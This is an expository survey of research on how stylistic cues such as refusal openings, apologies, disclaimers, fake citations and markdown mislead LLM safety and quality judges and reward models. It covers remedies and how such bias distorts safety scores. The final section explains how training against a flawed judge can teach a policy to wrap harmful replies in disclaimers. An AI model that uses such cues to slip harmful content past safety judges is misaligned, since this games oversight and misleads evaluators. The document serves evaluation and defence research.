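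This comparison shows that GPT-4o-mini could recognise the harmful content in nearly all of these replies, so its failures under the general rubric came from how it applied the instructions. The shorter rubric doesn't seem to have made the judge harsher overall. Based on the published flip rates, the model correctly passed roughly 260 of the 300 unaltered refusals under each rubric.

It is much less clear which change made the difference. The rubrics differ in length, in how they define harm, in how much they say about refusals and in whether they list special cases. The general rubric may draw so much attention to refusals that a judge that answers "yes" to the refusal question then tends to answer "no" on harm. That would explain why the rubric's warning was not enough, but testing it would mean changing one element at a time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the shortest content-only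 rubric is the hardest to fool. The evidence covers only two rubrics and one model, so this is a reasonable suggestion for what to try next, but not yet a general rule.

DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also used the general rubric, and the refusal opening flipped at most 3.5% of their verdicts. The weakness therefore comes from combining GPT-4o-mini with that rubric, so an operator has to test a new rubric on the model that will use it.

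A rubric can also help with one cue and not with another. When Zhou and colleagues added a lecture about danger to refusals, 2.3% of correct verdicts flipped under the shorter rubric and 0.4% under the general one. The higher figure represents only six replies and is not significant after correction, so it may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 in its standard moderation format, without a rubric, so their results don't show whether different instructions would have made it respond less to cues.

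### Switching off format features

Two groups have intervened directly inside the judge instead of rewriting its instructions. They worked with *reward models*, judges that give each reply a numerical score, which developers use to train other models. Reward models are usually trained on human preferences. The ones in these experiments judge quality, and their weights are openly available, so researchers can read and edit their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text.

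Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, looked for the parts of a reward model that respond to markdown. This is difficult to do with raw activations, because each one helps to represent many different things. Sun and colleagues therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. An encoder turns the activations *h* into features *f*, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them. Training minimises

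$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\mathrm{Dec}(f)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can name. Sun and colleagues found one that responds to markdown's bold markers, whether the text is a property listing or a company announcement.

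To find such features, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and make a plain copy of each by removing only the markup. They ran both versions through the reward model and measured how much more active each feature was on the markdown version. They then selected the top ten features, using a ranking that favoured a large average difference that varied little between pairs. When the reward model scores a new reply, SteerRM translates the model's activations into features, sets those ten to zero and translates the result back before the model continues. The model's weights don't change.

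Sun and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, where a reward model chooses between a right and a wrong answer under different combinations of formatting. The table shows their results, averaged over six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Formatting of the two answers | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with SteerRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer has better formatting (Easy) | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| Both have the same formatting (Normal) | 74.2 | 73.1 |
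| Wrong answer has better formatting (Hard) | 46.2 | 53.5 |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 points on Easy ones. Part of that loss is intended, since the models had been getting some Easy pairs right because of the formatting. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 69.5% to 69.9%.

If formatting had no influence, the models should be about as accurate on the Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the better formatting, as on the Easy pairs. SteerRM narrowed the gap from 42 points to 30, so most of the influence of style remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from stylistic differences other than markdown. Even with SteerRM, the models were only slightly better than chance on the Hard pairs.

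The experiment is still good evidence about the cause of the bias, because switching off ten features changed the models' choices. Sun and colleagues got much worse results from a cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between markdown and plain activations from every reply. In two of the models, accuracy rose above 80% on Hard pairs but dropped to about 20% on Easy ones, which suggests that those models now favoured plain text. In the other four, accuracy on pairs with the same formatting fell to between 46% and 61%.

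Most of the format features are in the first few layers, where the model detects markdown, as any language model must. The preference for markdown depends on how later layers use that information. Sun and colleagues' transfer test supports this distinction. They took the features they had found in one reward model and switched them off in the other five. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose in all five, but in the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy pairs and from 66.5% to 60.0% overall. The models share the features but rely on them to different degrees, so the features to switch off have to be chosen separately for each judge.

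Accuracy on RM-Bench's safety questions fell in all six models, by an average of 0.8 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the small change to strong content signals in these questions. But the average combines the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, whose gains and losses partly cancel, so it can't show that formatting has little influence on safety judgments. A small test of politeness is more relevant to apologies. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers reduced one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

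In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. Their method, CIRM, targets five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each feature. CIRM holds those neurons at their median values while the reward model scores a reply. The neurons then have the same values for any two competing replies, so a difference in length, for example, can no longer affect the scores through them, though it may still do so through other parts of the model.

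CIRM had small and mixed effects. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, it raised accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% in a reward model with two billion parameters, but lowered it from 49.8% to 49.0% in one with seven billion. CIRM edited 1.7% of the smaller model's neurons and only 0.085% of the larger one's, which may be why the larger model's accuracy hardly changed.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM mostly avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs. This is an advantage, but a much simpler method had higher overall accuracy. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each character gave 68.9% on the smaller model and 73.0% on the larger one, compared with 68.6% and 71.2% for CIRM. The penalty lowered accuracy on Easy pairs by about 3 and 6 points respectively, so the better choice depends on which errors matter more.

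CIRM did help when Shinoda and colleagues used the edited reward models to choose training data for two chatbots. The chatbots' length-adjusted win rates were 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than with the unedited models. However, GPT-4 Turbo judged those comparisons and may share some of the same biases.

Both methods need access to the judge's activations, so an operator who can reach the judge only through a company's interface can't use them. SteerRM also needs a sparse autoencoder that fits the judge.

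### Juries

That operator can still ask several judges and take the majority verdict, which helps when the judges make different errors. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful replies independently, the majority misses about 10%. If all three miss the same replies, the majority still misses 20%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assembled three juries from their 11 judges. One contained the larger models from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. The third, the "Strong" jury, contained Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Most cues had little effect on Command R Plus, while the other two agreed well with human annotators and had opposite position biases. The Strong jury was the most robust of the three and much less sensitive to cues than a typical individual judge, but apologies and position still affected it. All three juries agreed with people about as well as the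 best single judges did.

The jurors' individual scores suggest why. In tie detection, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both strongly preferred the apologetic copy, while Command R Plus was almost neutral. Command R, the only judge that preferred the copy without an apology, was not on the jury. The jurors' position biases did not fully cancel out either. In the win-rate test, Llama 3 70B favoured the first reply by 18 points and Command R Plus favoured it by 13, while Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by 16.

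Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked the jurors using the same tests they then used to evaluate the jury, so the jury is probably somewhat less robust to new material or new cues than it was in those tests. Balancing jurors with opposite biases also works only for biases that someone has measured.

A jury of safety judges with different weaknesses might do better. In the wrapper experiment, GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable mainly to the refusal opening, Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to the claim of a university course, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was vulnerable to neither. A majority vote among these three would pass a harmful reply only if at least two missed it. However, a reply that combined a refusal with a course claim might mislead both GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. Zhou and colleagues recommend such panels but did not test one.

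### Warnings and self-critique

Telling the judge about the bias takes fewer resources. Yin and colleagues compared two ways to do this in quality judges. In *bias-aware prompting*, the instructions describe a particular bias before the judge chooses. The warning about authority, for example, is that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that an answer without references may be right. In *self-debiasing*, the judge chooses under the ordinary instructions, reviews its choice for signs of a named bias, then decides again.

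They tested both methods on seven biases, including those in their authority and confidence benchmarks. A third new benchmark, for formatting, makes wrong answers to arithmetic problems look like textbook solutions and leaves the right answers in plain text. The length benchmark also uses arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer.

| Cue and judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
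|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Authority, gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Authority, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confidence, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Confidence, gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Confidence, Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Formatting, gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
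| Formatting, Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Length, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Length, gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Length, Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Warnings helped most against invented citations, raising accuracy by 12 to 24 points. They had little effect on length bias and slightly lowered accuracy on formatting. Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, but corrected fewer authority errors than warnings did. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 authority errors, self-critique fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62.

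Yin and colleagues found a recurring reason for the difference. In its review, the judge would identify the fake citation and false claim but still rate its choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The review instructions probably contributed by requiring clear, specific evidence of bias and treating ambiguous cases as unbiased, which makes a first choice harder to overturn.

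These accuracy figures may overstate how much the judging improved. The new benchmarks always attach the cue to the wrong answer. A judge that reacted to the warning by rejecting every answer with a citation would score 100% on the authority benchmark, but it would also reject correct answers with real sources. To detect this over-correction, a benchmark would also need pairs in which the right answer has the citation.

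Some evidence suggests that the judges did not simply reverse their preferences. The warning about formatting did not help, as it should have if they had. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved when the review covered all seven biases without saying which one applied, reaching 84.4% accuracy on the authority benchmark, the same as when the review named the bias. When the review asked only about "any systematic bias", accuracy was 80.8%, two points above the ordinary prompt. The review apparently had to describe authority bias, but did not have to identify it as the one under test.

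The ordinary prompt already told the judges to be objective and avoid bias, so the gains came from more specific advice. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o-mini's failure to follow an equally specific instruction about refusals. However, the tasks differed, and the judges that Yin and colleagues tested are newer and all reasoned by default before answering, while GPT-4o-mini had to answer at once. A warning may work only when the judge has enough ability, or enough room to reason, to apply it.

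Yin and colleagues also tried using an external critic, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to detect four biases, to review the judges' choices. It lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations involving the new benchmarks. They attribute this to biases the critic had not seen in training. That can't be the full explanation, because the critic also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers was switched, and position was one of the four biases it had learned. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

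### Reasoning before the verdict

If hasty answers leave judges open to cues, asking them to write out their reasoning first should help. Soumik tested this between April and June 2025 in a comparison of nine strategies, using the five quality judges that had compared markdown with prose. In one strategy, the judge had to write a step-by-step analysis before its verdict. A combined strategy added a five-part rubric to that analysis and ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie.

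Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown most consistently. On a scale from −1 to +1, the bias score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both judges still clearly preferred markdown. The combined strategy includes the same kind of analysis but did not keep this benefit. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.74 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.73, slightly above its original +0.68.

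Yet the combined strategy produced the largest gains in agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of model answers with human preferences. The table shows those figures beside each judge's preference for longer answers that add no new facts. A positive preference score means the judge favoured the longer answer.

| Judge | Agreement, ordinary prompt (%) | Agreement, combined strategy (%) | Length bias, ordinary prompt | Length bias, step-by-step | Length bias, combined strategy |
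|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The three judges whose agreement with people improved most also became more favourable to padding. With only 50 pairs for each judge, the smaller changes in length bias could be noise, but GPT-4o's move from neutral to +0.26 under step-by-step analysis is large. Asking a judge to examine completeness or depth may lead it to reward elaboration. An operator who chose a strategy because it improved the judge's agreement with people could therefore make the judge more sensitive to length without noticing.

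Soumik's paper reports in some places that three improvements in agreement remain significant after correction for multiple testing, and in others that two do. The difference seems to come from the choice of statistical test. The combined strategy's gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant under both tests, while the gain from step-by-step analysis alone for Claude Sonnet 4 remains significant only in a regression.

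Reasoning also helped on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficially appealing features. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%, but the other four judges gained at most four points. Comparing the answers in both orders, a remedy for position bias, lowered accuracy for all five judges when used without added analysis. Each LLMBar pair has a clearly better answer, so every tie this procedure produces counts as an error.

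Evidence on reasoning in safety judges is weaker. In the wrapper experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b could write up to 4,000 tokens before its verdict, compared with 16 for the rubric judges and 20 for Llama Guard 4. It used the general rubric that had failed with GPT-4o-mini, yet no wrapper flipped more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, which is below its noise floor. But it is also a different model with specialised training, and either difference could explain the result. Giving GPT-4o-mini the same rubric and space to reason before its verdict would be a simple way to separate the effect of reasoning from these other explanations.

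Reasoning may also create a weakness. Zhou and colleagues cite *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), in which Wang and colleagues found that text written in the style of reasoning can sway judges, a bias they call "superficial reflection". Zhou and colleagues designed their mock safety reasoning as a version of this cue for safety judges. It flipped none of the correct verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reasoning guard, but one guard and one fixed passage are too little to show that reasoning safety judges in general are immune.

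### Larger judges

Larger models were not reliably more robust in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests. Apologies shifted win rates more for the smaller model in most families, and the researchers suggest that small models may inherit and exaggerate verbal associations when trained on the output of larger ones. But in the win-rate test, the smaller Llama, Command R and Mistral models had less position bias than their larger counterparts. Llama 3 8B's bias was 4 points, against 18 for the 70B model. In the Claude and GPT-4 families, the smaller models had more position bias.

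When the two replies were identical, the Llama result reversed. Llama 3 8B favoured the first copy by 64 points, while the 70B model favoured it by only 9. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that larger models are better at detecting identical replies and declaring a tie. This helps little in ordinary comparisons, where the replies differ, so a good score on identical copies can make a judge look more robust than it is in practice.

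Among newer quality judges, the frontier model did best on most of Yin and colleagues' benchmarks, but the prompt sometimes mattered more than the model. With a warning about authority, gpt-oss-120b chose the wrong answer in 17.2% of pairs, compared with 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 without the warning. The warning adds almost no expense, but the operator must know in advance which cue to describe.

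## What cue-sensitive judges do to reported safety scores

A safety score is an average over many verdicts, so a cue's effect on the score depends on how many replies contain it and how often it flips a verdict. One model's score may move by only a few points. Comparisons between models are more easily distorted, because models differ in how often they use a cue and how often it misleads the judge.

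### From single verdicts to a reported rate

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's replies is truly unsafe, that a share *s* of those unsafe replies carries a cue, and that the judge passes a share *f* of the replies that carry it. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it misses *psf* of all replies, and the measured rate is

$$p - psf = p(1-sf)$$

Suppose a model has a true unsafe rate *p* of 30% and puts the cue in every unsafe reply. If *f* is 19.9%, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate under the refusal opening, the measured rate is 0.30 × (1 − 0.199), or 24.0%. The model looks six points safer even though the harmful content is the same. This calculation is a special case of the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, with a true positive rate of 1 − *sf* and no false alarms.

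The cue hides the same fraction of harm whatever *p* is, so the loss in points is largest for the most dangerous models, reaching 16 points at *p* = 80%. The frequency of the cue matters just as much. If only one unsafe reply in ten carries it, the 30% model scores 29.4%, a difference few benchmarks could detect. Zhou and colleagues added the refusal opening to every harmful reply, so their experiment measures *f* but not *s*.

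Real judges also make mistakes when there is no cue. GPT-4o-mini missed 3% of the harmful replies and flagged about 13% of the refusals. With those error rates, a model that gives harmful replies 30% of the time would score 38.4%. If every harmful reply then opened with a refusal, the score would fall to 32.8%, closer to the true rate, because the extra misses would offset some of the false alarms. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that a judge resists cues.

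The formula also treats *f* as a fixed property of the judge. If a model adds disclaimers mainly to its vaguer harmful answers, which are closer to the borderline, the flip rate on those answers could be higher than average.

### When the bias cancels in a comparison

If two models use the cue equally often and it flips the judge's verdicts at the same rate for both, the measured gap between them is

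$$(p_A-p_B)(1-sf)$$

If two models use the cues equally often, the gap between their reported rates shrinks but their order stays correct. The order can reverse if one model uses the cues more than the other. The table compares model A, which has a true rate of 30%, with model B, which has a true rate of 25%, under three assumptions.

| Use of the cue in unsafe replies | Flip rate for A and B | A's score | B's score |
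|---|---|---|---|
| Both always use it | 19.9% and 19.9% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Only A uses it | 19.9% and none | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Both always use it | 38.6% and 8.1% | 18.4% | 23.0% |

The last row gives GPT-4o-mini's flip rates for replies from Vicuna-13B and GPT-4. The same sentence misled this judge almost five times as often on one model's replies as on the other's, so equal use of the sentence is not enough to preserve the models' order. Apart from coincidence, the bias preserves the order only if the sentence also misleads the judge equally often on both models' replies.

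Published results contain reversals of this kind, though their causes are less clear. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge. They also discuss HarmBench's finding that measured attack success falls as replies get longer. Adding text to the end of a reply can't normally make the harmful text before it harmless, so they suspect the judge's error rate changes with length.

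### An audit of flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest comparison of safety judges with human labels among the experiments described here. The team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. Annotators rated the replies on the five-point scale that counts partial compliance with disclaimers as harmful. They also counted as harmful attempts that would fail in practice, such as malicious code that doesn't run. The team labelled 2,370 replies and paid outside annotators to label another 4,272. A review of 90 of the outside annotators' assignments found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

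The team then tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. On replies to unmodified harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the topic, and no single factor explained the failures. Moving the decision threshold did not help much. For example, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

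These figures describe hard cases, because annotators saw only replies that an automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already selected as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the other judges would probably have scored better on everything the attacks produced. The audit is strong evidence about false alarms but provides little evidence about missed harm, the error that matters most for cues. If an apology led StrongREJECT to rate a harmful reply as safe, no annotator saw that reply.

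The paper also reports some numbers inconsistently. It gives the sample size as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. It reverses two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are probably right, since the paper says that replies become rarer as the harm score rises. If so, only about 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the sample as relatively balanced.

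A judge's *precision* is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. The team corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, an attack that samples many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful went from the highest success rate to the lowest. But for one reply per request, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues shows what this correction leaves out:

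$$\mathrm{ASR}\times\text{precision}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$$

Multiplying the score by the judge's precision removes the false alarms but does not add back the harmful replies the judge missed. In the earlier example, where the true rate is 30%, it would lower the cue-affected score from 32.8% to 23.5%, which is further from the true rate. A correction designed for inflated attack scores can therefore make a model that writes disclaimers look even safer.

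The team also suggests collecting several flagged replies for each request before declaring success, which again guards only against false alarms. Its other proposal is ReliableBench, a subset of 41 requests on which average judge accuracy was 70%. The paper gives the accuracy on all 100 requests as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The team chose the 41 requests because judges were accurate on them in the same data, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. Benchmarks that keep only easily judged requests would also leave out the kinds of harm that judges assess least accurately.

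### Rankings without any cue

Zhou and colleagues also used their replies to rank four models by safety. Before they added any wrapper, all eight judges gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of the 600 replies. The crude keyword matcher accounts for some of the disagreement. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 59.9%, for the matcher and GPT-4o-mini with the StrongREJECT-style rubric, to 94.2%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric. Depending on the judge, the safest model was Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

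To test how stable these rankings were, Zhou and colleagues resampled each model's replies 2,000 times and counted how often the same model came out safest. For six of the seven language-model judges, this happened between 39% and 85% of the time. Only gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was nearly always consistent, at 98%. The order of the models changed when wrappers were added, but the rankings were too unstable for the researchers to attribute the changes to the wrappers.

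The design of the set explains much of the instability. The judges' unsafe rates are mostly above 90%, so the ranking must use only the 300 harmful replies, 75 from each model. The benchmark labels all of these replies harmful, so the four models are tied, and the rankings reflect little except which model's replies each judge happened to miss. This is weak evidence about leaderboards on which models truly differ. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that showing that a cue reverses a ranking would take a set with larger differences between models.

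Their counts do show that a refusal opening can widen the gap between models. Without a wrapper, GPT-4o-mini flagged all 75 harmful replies from GPT-3.5 and 70 of the 75 from Vicuna-13B, a gap of 7 points. With the refusal opening, it flagged 69 from GPT-3.5 and between 43 and 45 from Vicuna-13B, a gap of at least 32 points. Vicuna-13B ranked first both times, but its apparent lead more than quadrupled.

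Random errors do much less damage to a ranking. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety across countries and cultures, tested this with 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped labels at rates based on the judge's observed disagreements. The average rank correlation with the original results stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. Cues distort rankings more because they mostly affect the models that use them, whereas random flips affect all models about equally. The paper states that its simulations do not rule out systematic bias.

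### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. In the experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often, at 71%, yet it strongly preferred apologetic replies. Apologies barely affected Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%. Across all 11 judges, the published figures give a correlation between agreement with people and strength of reaction to an apology of about 0.5 in tie detection and about 0.1 in the win-rate test. Eleven judges are too few to conclude that better agreement goes with greater sensitivity, but the figures show no sign of the opposite.

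A useless judge can pass the usual check. Suppose that half the replies in a test set are safe, and that 80% of the safe replies and 10% of the unsafe ones contain an apology. A program that labels every apologetic reply safe and everything else unsafe would be right 85% of the time. If a new model apologised in every unsafe reply, the program would label all of them safe, and its accuracy would drop to 40%. The original test could not have revealed this problem because so few of its unsafe replies contained an apology.

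A judge's overall agreement with people also depends on the benchmark's mix of topics. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, Llama 3 70B agreed with people on 78% of the pairs about child sexual abuse material but only 59% of those about self-harm, so its overall agreement would have been lower on a benchmark with more self-harm requests.

Agreement among judges cannot replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges mislabelled a reply, the remaining judge usually did too, and one judge's accuracy on such replies was 17%.

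### Correcting a score with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the reported rate can be corrected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen developed for medical screening in 1978. In the terms used for safety judges, it is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

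People label a sample of replies, called the calibration set, and comparing the judge's verdicts with their labels gives the two error rates. Correcting the score with these rates adds back harm the judge missed and removes false alarms, whereas multiplying by precision only removes false alarms. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both samples. In one of their examples, narrowing the interval to less than ten points takes about 200 labelled replies.

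The correction fails if the calibration replies lack the cue. In the earlier example, the cue lowered GPT-4o-mini's score to 32.8% for a model with a true rate of 30%. Correcting that score with error rates measured on replies without the cue would give 23.3%, while using rates measured on replies with the cue would recover the true 30%. The calibration replies therefore have to resemble those of the model being evaluated, including in style.

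Reusing one calibration set for several models saves work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can make the better model look worse. The paper tested quality judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates shared across the two models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

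The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which measures how well the judge separates good replies from bad ones. This was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Another method, which starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

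Fiedler recommends publishing TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. These figures would have made the problem clear on biology, but they are less useful when models score close together. On mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judge's quality did not differ detectably between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. The exam results can't show how large such errors are for safety judges, but the same algebra applies.

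### Publishing a style-sensitivity figure

Zhou and colleagues propose a cheaper safeguard. Before publishing a safety score, researchers would add a standard set of wrappers to the replies, run the judge again and report the flip rate beside the score. They compare this to stating a physical instrument's measurement error. Their whole experiment cost less than $10 in fees. Counting changed verdicts takes no new human labels, though a strict flip rate does.

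The figure would help researchers choose a judge. If they saw that the claim of a university course misleads Llama Guard 4 but not gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, they would have a good reason to prefer the latter for replies that contain such claims. The figure should come with the noise floor, and with separate counts for each direction because a disclaimer makes some judges stricter.

A flip rate is misleading as a margin of error for the score because a cue usually pushes a given judge in one direction, while an ordinary margin allows for errors in both. It also overstates the effect on models that seldom use the cue, because it is calculated as if every reply contained it. Readers could estimate the shift only if researchers published *s*, the share of each model's harmful replies that already contain the cue. That share may change between versions of a model, particularly if developers train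 it against the same judge.

A fixed set of wrappers also misses some weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues' set, for example, would not have revealed the HarmBench classifier's weakness on harmful replies written as stories. Once the wrappers are public, a developer could train a judge to ignore those exact sentences without making it any less sensitive to other wordings.

Removing cues would be a more direct test than adding them. Researchers could delete a model's apologies and disclaimers, check that the harmful content is intact, and have the judge rescore the replies. The change in score would combine *s* and *f* for that model and judge, and show how much of the model's apparent safety depends on those sentences.

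## How training against a judge selects for a cue

If a cue misleads a judge, a model trained against that judge may come to use the cue more often. Nobody has to intend this, and the model doesn't need any information about how the judge works. The model only has to write the cue occasionally and get higher rewards for those replies than for its others.

### How a rewarded phrase spreads

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break into four steps. The policy writes several replies to one prompt, and the judge scores each of them. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average, and an update makes the above-average replies likelier and the others less likely. The comparison gives each reply an *advantage*:

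$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight harmful replies to a request, and the judge passes only the one that opens with a disclaimer. That reply gets an advantage of about +2.5, and each of the other seven gets about −0.35. The update raises the probability of the whole reply, including the disclaimer, because the reward doesn't indicate which words led the judge to pass it. The policy then writes disclaimers slightly more often, which gives the judge more chances to pass a reply that has one.

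Rad and colleagues compare this process to natural selection. GRPO can only amplify what the policy already writes, so a phrase with zero probability stays at zero. It also needs replies to the same prompt to get different scores. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, if all the replies to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Qwen's team removed such prompts before training a chatbot against its guard model.

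Rad and colleagues modelled a judge that passes every kind of bad reply at one rate and every kind of good reply at another. In their model, the judge's errors slow learning, but bad replies still disappear as long as the judge passes good replies more often than bad ones. Their programming experiments, which added random errors to the reward, switched from learning to unlearning at the predicted point. A cue breaks the assumption that all bad replies pass at the same rate, because it concentrates the errors on one kind. That kind can then score well even when the judge's average error rate is low.

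### Why the reward for helpfulness matters

A reward for safety alone favours plain refusal. Harmful replies with the refusal opening misled GPT-4o-mini 19.9% of the time, so they would receive an average reward of about 0.2 from that judge, while a plain refusal would receive close to 1. When Qwen trained a four-billion-parameter chatbot using only its guard model's verdicts, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

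Developers therefore usually reward helpfulness as well. The table shows how this changes the average reward for a harmful request under simple assumptions. The helpfulness judge gives 1 to any reply with the requested content and 0 to a plain refusal. The safety judge passes every refusal, fails every harmful reply without the cue, and passes 19.9% of those with it.

| Reply to a harmful request | Safety only | Helpfulness plus safety | Helpfulness times safety |
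|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Plain compliance | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Compliance with the cue | 0.199 | 1 + 0.199 = 1.199 | 1 × 0.199 = 0.199 |

When the rewards are added together, refusal and plain compliance tie, and compliance that includes the cue does better than both on average. GRPO magnifies this lead. If the safety judge passes one reply with the cue, that reply earns 2 while the other seven earn 1, and its advantage is again about +2.5. If the judge fails it, all eight earn 1 and every advantage is zero, so in this idealised case training can reinforce the cue but never penalises it.

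The tie depends on the equal weights. If helpfulness is worth only *w* points, a harmful reply with the cue beats a refusal when *w* + 0.199 exceeds 1, so *w* must be above about 0.8. At any weight, though, a harmful reply with the cue scores higher than the same reply without it.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies the two scores, part of a training approach that OpenAI used for GPT-5. A clearly unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is. In the table, the cue still comes out ahead because a plain refusal also earns nothing. But the paper's helpfulness score gives credit to well-explained refusals that offer useful alternatives. Any refusal with a helpfulness score above 0.199 would beat the cue, whether developers multiply or add the scores. How the helpfulness judge scores a good refusal therefore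 matters at least as much as that choice.

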